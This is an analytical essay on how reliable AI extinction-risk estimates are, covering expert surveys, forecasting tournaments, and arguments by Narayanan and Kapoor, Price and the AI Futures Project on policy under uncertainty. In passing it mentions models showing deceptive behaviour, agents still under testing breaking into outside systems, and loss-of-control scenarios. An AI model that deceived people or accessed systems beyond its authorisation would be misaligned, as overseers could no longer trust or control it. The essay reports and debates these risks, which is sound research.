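People trust weather forecasters without understanding their models, because it rains on about 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can earn this kind of trust for very small probabilities.

They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give the same forecast on 99% of questions, and on the rest the second is off by no more than a percentage point. They calculate how many forecasts each would have to make before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of a better score. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability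 they gave to what happened, the number is around a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, it is around a trillion.

The numbers are this large only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would mostly cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About a thousand would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. So skill with small probabilities can in principle be measured, but nobody has the forecasting record needed to do this, and someone good at predicting dam failures and freak storms might still be bad at predicting what AI will do.

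Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who cannot decide between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to answer closer to 1%.

### What the experts answered

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. One version of the question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Another asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and a third added a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other two. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when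 it defended its methods in a 2025 post, *FAQ*.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on the number, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates and acknowledges that many respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction.

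Participants in the 2022 tournament put more effort into each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from June to October. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

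*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the world's population below 5,000. The median forecast was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

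Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a neutral sample. Readers of the full report, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually concerned.

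By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records, but undermine their advice that forecasting specialists' estimates deserve weight if anybody's do, because the specialists had no clear advantage.

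Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters might reasonably raise their estimates of the danger in response, but this would close only part of the gap between them and the experts. When the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. Hadshar reports that these figures come from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered.

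The Forecasting Research Institute ran another study in April and May 2023, smaller and more intensive, which it described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics estimated it at 0.12%. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about experts in general.

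### How the wording changes the answer

The newest figures look even less consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at 0.08% if AI improves slowly, and at 1% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then. The institute's summary gives no sample size or response rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, over three anonymous rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities,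 such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%.

Most of the difference comes from what each study counted as a disaster.

| Study | Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
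| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 30 AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% and 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Three-round study, late 2025 | 272 experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm by late 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |

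(The last estimate is an average and the others are medians.)

Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, while a single cyberattack could cost $100 billion and kill nobody. The 2026 panel also answered a question closer to the one Saeri and colleagues asked, about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these suggests about 15% by 2031, which is not far from 21.5%. A person could consistently believe that a costly AI disaster is fairly likely within a few years and that one on the scale of the Black Death is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

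The format in which people answer can affect their estimates even more than the definition does. During the tournament, the organisers also surveyed members of the public about human extinction. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

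AI Impacts doubts that experts make the same mistake. It argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that, to its knowledge, only one study has found the effect. But until somebody runs the same test on AI researchers, nobody knows how much of their 5% comes from being asked to answer in percentages.

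Specialists can also misreport what they asked. The 2026 panel is part of a long-running project called LEAP, and an earlier LEAP report presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually been guessing what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

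### Why experts disagree

Field suggests that AI experts' scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 usable responses (about 10%), mostly from academics. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is the second step of the classic argument for worry. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

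His other results give this explanation only modest support. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three warned about the dangers of technology: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the passages had no statistically significant effect.

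Only 87 people got past that part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and one short passage can teach only a little. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The experts also don't divide neatly into two camps. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

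In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments in interviews from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, claims about causes and forecasts made up 39% of the premises, the same share as claims about current facts. But claims about causes and forecasts accounted for about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements, compared with 19% for current facts and 11% for differences over values.

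LeCun and Yampolskiy, who were both guests, treat extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the field, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Still, the finding is somewhat encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts more easily than values. But the most useful evidence would come from systems nobody has built yet, which may be why months of argument in the tournament achieved so little.

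For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers closer to those systems and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their answers can't be used to estimate opinion across the field, because the interviewers looked for people who had published on self-improving AI and then asked them to suggest others. Krueger also campaigns for stopping AI development.

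Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more, since they see systems before the public does, but they also have a stronger motive to believe that their work will change the world. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If that happens, outside forecasters will have even less evidence for estimating the technology's dangers.

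### Deciding without a reliable number

Molly Hickman, who then worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already relies on some estimate of the risk, whether or not they write it down. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what that range of estimates is.

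Hickman adds that words are a poor substitute for numbers, because people understand phrases like "very unlikely" in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers have the same problem. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But the example supports Hickman's point more than theirs, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how differently she used the word.

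Hickman's best example of a useful forecast is less relevant. On 15 December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* was suggesting that Moscow probably would not attack Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters were predicting an event only weeks away, with new evidence arriving every day. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to that kind of forecasting, and they recommend something similar for AI, with predictions of its performance on realistic tasks and its effects on jobs. Forecasters in the tournament failed to foresee the Olympiad result, which suggests that these predictions will often be wrong too, but people will find out within a few years.

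AI Impacts argues more generally that every policy is a bet on the future. A legislator who votes against a safety law because nobody knows the probability is still betting that the danger is small enough to leave alone, or that the law would not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that in a free society the people who want restrictions have to justify them, but a vote against the law is a bet even if its supporters carry the burden of proof.

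Rough numbers can be good enough for some decisions. For someone with a small research budget, it hardly matters whether the true probability of extinction from AI is 0.38% or 3%. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of eight and the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters may have thought that work on AI was underfunded. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, they ended up putting nuclear weapons first.

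Deciding whether to pass a costly law also requires estimating how much it would change the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 3%. A licensing system that prevents one disaster in ten would reduce it to 2.7%, but one that drives development to a less careful country could raise it. Experts who agree on the 3% could still disagree about whether to pass the law because they expect it to have different effects.

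Some recent studies come closer to addressing this question. The 2026 panel's estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged that practical safety measures would reduce the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five. But worlds with slow and rapid AI progress differ in many ways, and no single law could turn one into the other. "Practical safety measures" also covers many policies. A legislator considering a ban on downloadable models would still need to know what that ban would prevent, and none of these surveys included that question.

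## Does calling a risk speculative justify setting it aside?

Governments have to decide how much attention a danger deserves even when nobody knows how likely it is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* acknowledges that existential risks are always somewhat speculative, because by the time anyone has concrete evidence it may be too late. But it argues that governments also need priorities, and gives an alien invasion as an example of a speculative risk they do not worry much about.

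Most people who call the danger from superintelligence speculative mean that it rests on arguments about future systems, with no past cases to count. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the word more narrowly, which helps explain why they give the danger less weight.

### Asteroids and nuclear war

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, but they didn't know it exactly, and further observations soon showed that it would almost certainly miss. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty is called stochastic, because the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

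Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when people don't know whether the true risk is zero but might find out through research. By this definition the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, which also include accidents, arms races and deliberate misuse. The paperclip maximiser, for example, could destroy humanity only if somebody gave enormous power to a system that took its instructions absurdly literally. They think people would notice this flaw much earlier. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might try to steal them, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

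Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should still take the danger of superintelligence into account. They recommend measures that would help whichever view of AI is right, such as research, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. When policies conflict, they give the danger less weight. They admit that encouraging competition and the release of downloadable models might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would cautiously do both and stay ready to change course. They reject the usual cost-benefit analysis because the effects of each policy are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They add that if AI is a normal technology, harms like inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

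### Does the distinction hold?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives the fullest reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander co-wrote. The paper argues that the category of speculative risk is incoherent, and that neglecting such risks would be a mistake even if the category were coherent.

They argue that the position is incoherent because forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, as with the asteroid. Human forecasters have to guess about both nuclear war and AI, without knowing facts that could settle either question, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan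 soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point was that the risk of nuclear war is certainly above zero. They never said that anyone could measure it, so the disagreement among forecasters does not refute them. Thousands of warheads exist, and the United States has used two atomic bombs in war. No comparable fact shows that people could lose control of a superintelligence. The argument about unknown facts is better because it makes the difference between the two kinds of risk a matter of degree, as the AI Futures Project describes it.

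*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts the distinction but classifies AI differently. It argues that the danger depends on billions of choices about how to use AI, on people who will misuse it and on how complex systems will behave, so it resembles nuclear war more than an asteroid. But the danger has elements of both. Researchers can investigate now whether training tends to produce systems that seek power, but not whether a company under pressure from a rival will skip a safety test in 2031. Research can therefore reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, and a government that waits for a definite answer may never get one.

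The AI Futures Project also applies the test to the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important, such as the erosion of social trust. Nobody has a precise model of how AI affects trust, and AI might even improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this kind of disruption has precedents, since the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality. This answer works well for inequality but less well for trust, so at least one of their own concerns looks speculative by their definition.

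Even a sound distinction between speculative and established risks would not justify giving the speculative ones less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that misalignment cannot cause a catastrophe and a 10% chance that the true risk is 20%. The overall risk, given what we know today, is 2%, the same as for a danger known to carry a 2% risk. But research on the speculative risk might show that it is actually zero or 20%. This is a reason to investigate early, and to postpone expensive measures if the answer will come in time to act on it.

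The answer for YR4 came seven years before the possible impact because governments had taken a speculative risk seriously. A telescope that NASA funds to look for dangerous asteroids discovered it in December 2024.

The AI Futures Project's case against neglecting speculative risks relies on an article from 3 March 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" distrusted such extrapolations and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does. The base-raters' method was respectable, but they got the pandemic badly wrong. The AI Futures Project thinks people who dismiss AI risk because it depends on unproven assumptions are reasoning the same way.

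One example cannot show how often this kind of reasoning fails. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when some people feared that gas from the comet's tail would poison them. It replies that it is only asking people to use their best judgement and not to assume that great uncertainty means safety. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a risk just because it is speculative, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't do that.

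COVID was also less speculative than superintelligence, because there had been earlier pandemics and doctors were already counting cases. But it still offers a lesson about the danger of waiting. If cases double every three days, a government that takes 15 days to become certain faces an outbreak 32 times as large. Whether AI could become dangerous that abruptly depends on how fast it can improve itself, so people who expect gradual progress have more reason to wait for evidence.

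### When should preparation start?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they see no need to plan for what comes after that. They compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity. They give no dates, but the AI Futures Project guesses from the analogy that they mean 50 to 100 years. It replies that even a danger so remote would threaten our children, and points out that people now wish earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics, built more houses and nuclear power stations, and borrowed less.

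These examples show that people put off work they know to be necessary. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistant bacteria in 1945. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that people can't do much about a danger whose form they don't know. For example, an engineer in 1780 could not have designed a fuse box.

The political scientist James Fearon raises a similar doubt about superintelligence, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk.

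That answers the claim that the threat is unlikely, but not the worry that early work would be useless. Some precautions, though, work without a detailed understanding of the threat. Port cities quarantined ships in the fourteenth century, and Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a hundred years before anyone discovered viruses. For AI, such precautions might include monitoring, expertise within government and reliable ways to shut systems down.

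AI researchers are also better placed than the engineer of 1780, because they have early versions of the technology to study. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour. They regard it as an engineering problem, but that means engineers can start working on it.

The right time to start also depends on the chance that the danger arrives early, not only on its most likely date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good safeguards take ten years to build, and that the danger has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 35% chance of arriving within 15. Waiting five years to start would then raise the chance that the safeguards come too late from 20% to 35%, even if the danger is most likely to arrive in 40 years.

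Rendall and colleagues think that even someone who considers the warnings probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them. They quote Stuart Russell, who compared betting that the danger will never materialise to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. The comparison is unfair to sceptics because it assumes there is a cliff. A fairer one would be driving in fog while some passengers say there is a cliff ahead and others disagree, in which case most drivers would slow down but few would abandon the car.

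### Big bang, low bar

The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Huw Price offers the title *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) as a slogan for this principle because he thinks even well-qualified people forget it in public debate. He would like the slogan to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Many institutions already require more proof from the side whose mistakes would do more damage. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

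Price applies this to AI. If people wrongly dismiss the danger, they could lose everything, whereas a false alarm would waste money and effort. So he thinks the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside, including experts. He asks whether they have realistically estimated their chance of being wrong. For example, a sceptic might be 99% sure of an argument that the risk is zero, but put the risk at 5% if the argument fails. Their overall estimate should then be 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

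Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictive laws. Their position is compatible with the seemingly opposite one, as Price's courtroom example shows. The prosecution has the burden of proof because the state wants to take away somebody's freedom, but police can open an investigation on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. A government could likewise take the danger from AI seriously on slight evidence and demand much more before banning anything.

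### Challenger and aviation

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier Thiokol, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo to his managers six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

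The people best placed to understand the danger had warned of it, and their superiors resisted the warning because it was inconvenient. Price sees a similar failing in journals that dismiss the fears of leading AI scientists. He acknowledges that the cases differ, since Boisjoly's team had designed the system they expected to fail, while superintelligence is not about to launch. NASA also had institutions to assess such warnings, though they failed, and Price thinks AI has no adequate ones.

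*Challenger* also gives him an answer to people who say that nobody has an objective probability for an AI disaster. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, whose estimates were closer to one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and failed catastrophically on two of them, about one in 68. The engineers' rough judgement was much closer to the actual rate than the official target was. But the engineers could draw on tests and earlier flights, which nobody can do for superintelligence.

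*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) describes a hypothetical closer to the AI case, in which an agency's scientists report a substantial risk that a new technology could cause enormous harm but cannot say precisely how large the risk is. Tokson argues that such uncertainty is no reason for policymakers to put off addressing the dangers of AI. It would be strange for the head of the agency to refuse to consider the risk until the scientists could quantify it.

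*Challenger* has two weaknesses as a guide to AI policy. One is hindsight, because people remember the warning that came true and forget most of the false ones. The other is that Boisjoly asked for very little. Waiting for warmer weather would have cost NASA some money and embarrassed it, but could hardly have made the seals more likely to fail. Some proposals for reducing the danger from AI require more or are less certain to help.

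Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard of safety. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the rate is about one accident in every 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could destroy the species. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI, 0.38% by 2100, is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, since a flight lasts hours and their estimate covers most of a century. But the superforecasters were the less worried group in that tournament, and their figure is still far higher than anyone would accept from an airline.

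This tells us how safe AI should be, but not which measures would make it safer. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want people to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. They think speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now. Someone who accepts Price's principle still has reason to study how AI is embedded in society, even though their advice seems to contradict the principle. A large possible loss is only a reason to look for a remedy, and whether the remedy works will depend on the companies and institutions that have to carry it out.

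### Pascal's mugging

A principle that gives so much weight to terrible outcomes might justify almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you multiply the reward by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, anyone could stop any project by describing an awful enough accident.

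Price considers this a reasonable objection in general, and thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. The mugger has no expertise, but some of the people worried about AI are leading scientists in the field. Price adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim, even one as low as 0.38% (about one in 260), are far from tiny.

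Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust any of these figures, so Price's second answer will not persuade them. But they can't easily use the Pascal's mugging objection against him either, because it depends on the probability being tiny. LeCun could use it, since he puts the risk at effectively zero, but he would have to defend his confidence.

Some people treat extinction as infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. Any measure with the slightest chance of preventing extinction, however absurd, would then have infinite expected value, so we could no longer use expected value to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object to this reasoning. *ai is not normal technology* comes close to the same mistake when it argues that the impact is large enough to dwarf the probability. The size of the loss matters, but a policy also has to make the loss less likely.

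### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A doctoral researcher commenting on Marcus's newsletter suggests starting from decisions, because a probability of doom matters only when it affects what somebody should do. A measure is worth taking when p × f × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of a disaster, f is the share of the risk that the measure removes, L is the loss the disaster would cause and C is the cost of the measure.

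Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction counts as a loss of $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people. A research programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worth the money if the probability of extinction is above one in 80,000. If the disaster would cost only $8 trillion, the probability would have to be above one in 80. This illustrates Price's principle that a loss a thousand times larger justifies the same spending at a probability a thousand times lower.

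Suppose a drastic measure, such as a worldwide ban on training large models, would cost $500 billion and remove a fifth of a 0.1% risk of extinction. Multiplying 0.1% by a fifth and by the $8,000 trillion at stake gives a benefit of $1.6 trillion, so the ban looks well worth its cost.

But the ban might backfire, for instance by pushing development into secret military projects. Suppose it lowers the risk by f with probability s, and otherwise raises the risk by f. The expected reduction is then s × f − (1 − s) × f, or (2s − 1) × f.

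| Chance that the ban helps (s) | Expected change in the risk | Benefit if the loss is $8,000 trillion | Benefit if the loss is $80,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% lower | $1.28 trillion | $12.8 trillion |
| 60% | 4% lower | $0.32 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 50% | None | Zero | Zero |
| 40% | 4% higher | −$0.32 trillion | −$3.2 trillion |

With the smaller loss, the ban is worth $500 billion only if the chance that it helps is above about 66%. Making the loss ten times larger lowers that figure to about 52%, but no loss is large enough to bring it down to 50%. A larger loss increases both the value of a helpful measure and the damage from a harmful one, but it doesn't show which kind a measure is. The critics can therefore reasonably reply to Price that knowing the stakes are enormous doesn't help somebody who cannot tell whether a ban would help or hurt.

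The reply is weaker if a measure would do more good when it works than harm when it fails. If a ban would either lower the risk by 20% or raise it by 5%, it reduces the risk on average if it has more than a one-in-five chance of helping. Critics therefore have to argue that a backfire would do a lot of harm, as well as that it could happen.

Price's principle is strongest for research. Suppose that the ban is equally likely to help or hurt, and that a study could establish which. Without the study, the government should not impose the ban, because it would pay $500 billion for an expected benefit of zero. With the study, there is an even chance of learning that the ban works, in which case the ban would be worth $1.1 trillion after subtracting its cost. If the study finds that the ban would hurt, the government does nothing. The study is therefore worth up to $550 billion, and a larger loss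 would make it worth even more. No real study could be that conclusive, but a much less reliable one would still be worth far more than it cost.

Monitoring and preparation are also fairly cheap, and they are much less likely to backfire than a ban, though they still could. Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment techniques were key to turning language models into commercial products, so research meant to make AI safer may also have sped up its spread.

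Uncertainty about whether restrictions would raise or lower existential risk is a problem for their opponents as well as their supporters. Aryeh Englander, in a comment at AI Snake Oil, joined Hickman in challenging the 2024 essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. He thought it unclear whether restricting AI development was right or wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor do give reasons for their claim, such as the danger of relying on a few companies whose safeguards might all fail in the same way. But they are still making a prediction, and they have no more past cases to test it against than people who predict extinction do.

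The essay recommends, in a passage Englander quotes, that governments choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Rules that require companies to report accidents would pass this test. But the test is too strict as a general rule. People buy fire extinguishers because they don't know whether their house will catch fire, even though the money is wasted if it never does.

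When nobody knows whether a policy will raise or lower the risk, it helps to choose one that can be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor's readiness to change course is therefore sensible, but it fits some of their recommendations better than others. A government can repeal a reporting rule or end a temporary pause, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

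## What does a practical focus on building and deployment involve?

Governments can order pauses and require reports, but hospitals, banks and software companies make most of the decisions about how people use AI. The argument for a practical focus is that improving these decisions prevents harm now and would still be useful if somebody built a superintelligence.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) starts from the long chain of causes between an improvement in AI's abilities and any effect on society. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. People can therefore intervene at many points, and the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems. They add that many limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For instance,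 a bank's payment limit still applies when the program requesting a payment becomes more capable.

The line between development and deployment is not always clear. In the summer of 2026, agents that companies were still testing broke into outside systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is a form of deployment, whatever the company calls it. That is reasonable, but a system deployed in this sense can do damage before it has any customers, when outsiders have had little chance to intervene.

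### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use one. Adaptation comes later, when organisations and laws change to suit the technology. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the technology has diffused when law firms widely use the tool. Adaptation might then mean changing how the firms charge, since a firm that bills by the hour gains little from finishing in half the time.

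Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little by itself. The large gains came after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors, which took decades. He also argues that slow adoption holds back innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. The need to learn by doing applies to most jobs, though hardly to mathematics.

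Figures from 2026 show that many people use AI but few use it heavily. A quarter of American businesses use it, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

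Narayanan's slides explain how AI can be widely used but have a small effect. They estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.1% to 0.9%.

The obvious objection is that AI could spread much faster than electricity did, because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that health care organisations, which took ten years and $27 billion in federal incentives to adopt electronic records, have recently deployed AI at more than twice the rate of the broader economy. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily AI spreads, since many of the new tools run on those same records. But this also supports the objection, because earlier investments have already removed many of the obstacles.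 AI might even help organisations redesign their work around it, which electric motors could not do.

So far, the business figures fit the gradual view better. They don't show that large effects will take decades, because companies have had little time to reorganise around the systems released in 2026. They are also weak evidence of how cautiously organisations adopt AI, since a hospital can install a tool quickly and discover only years later that it works badly.

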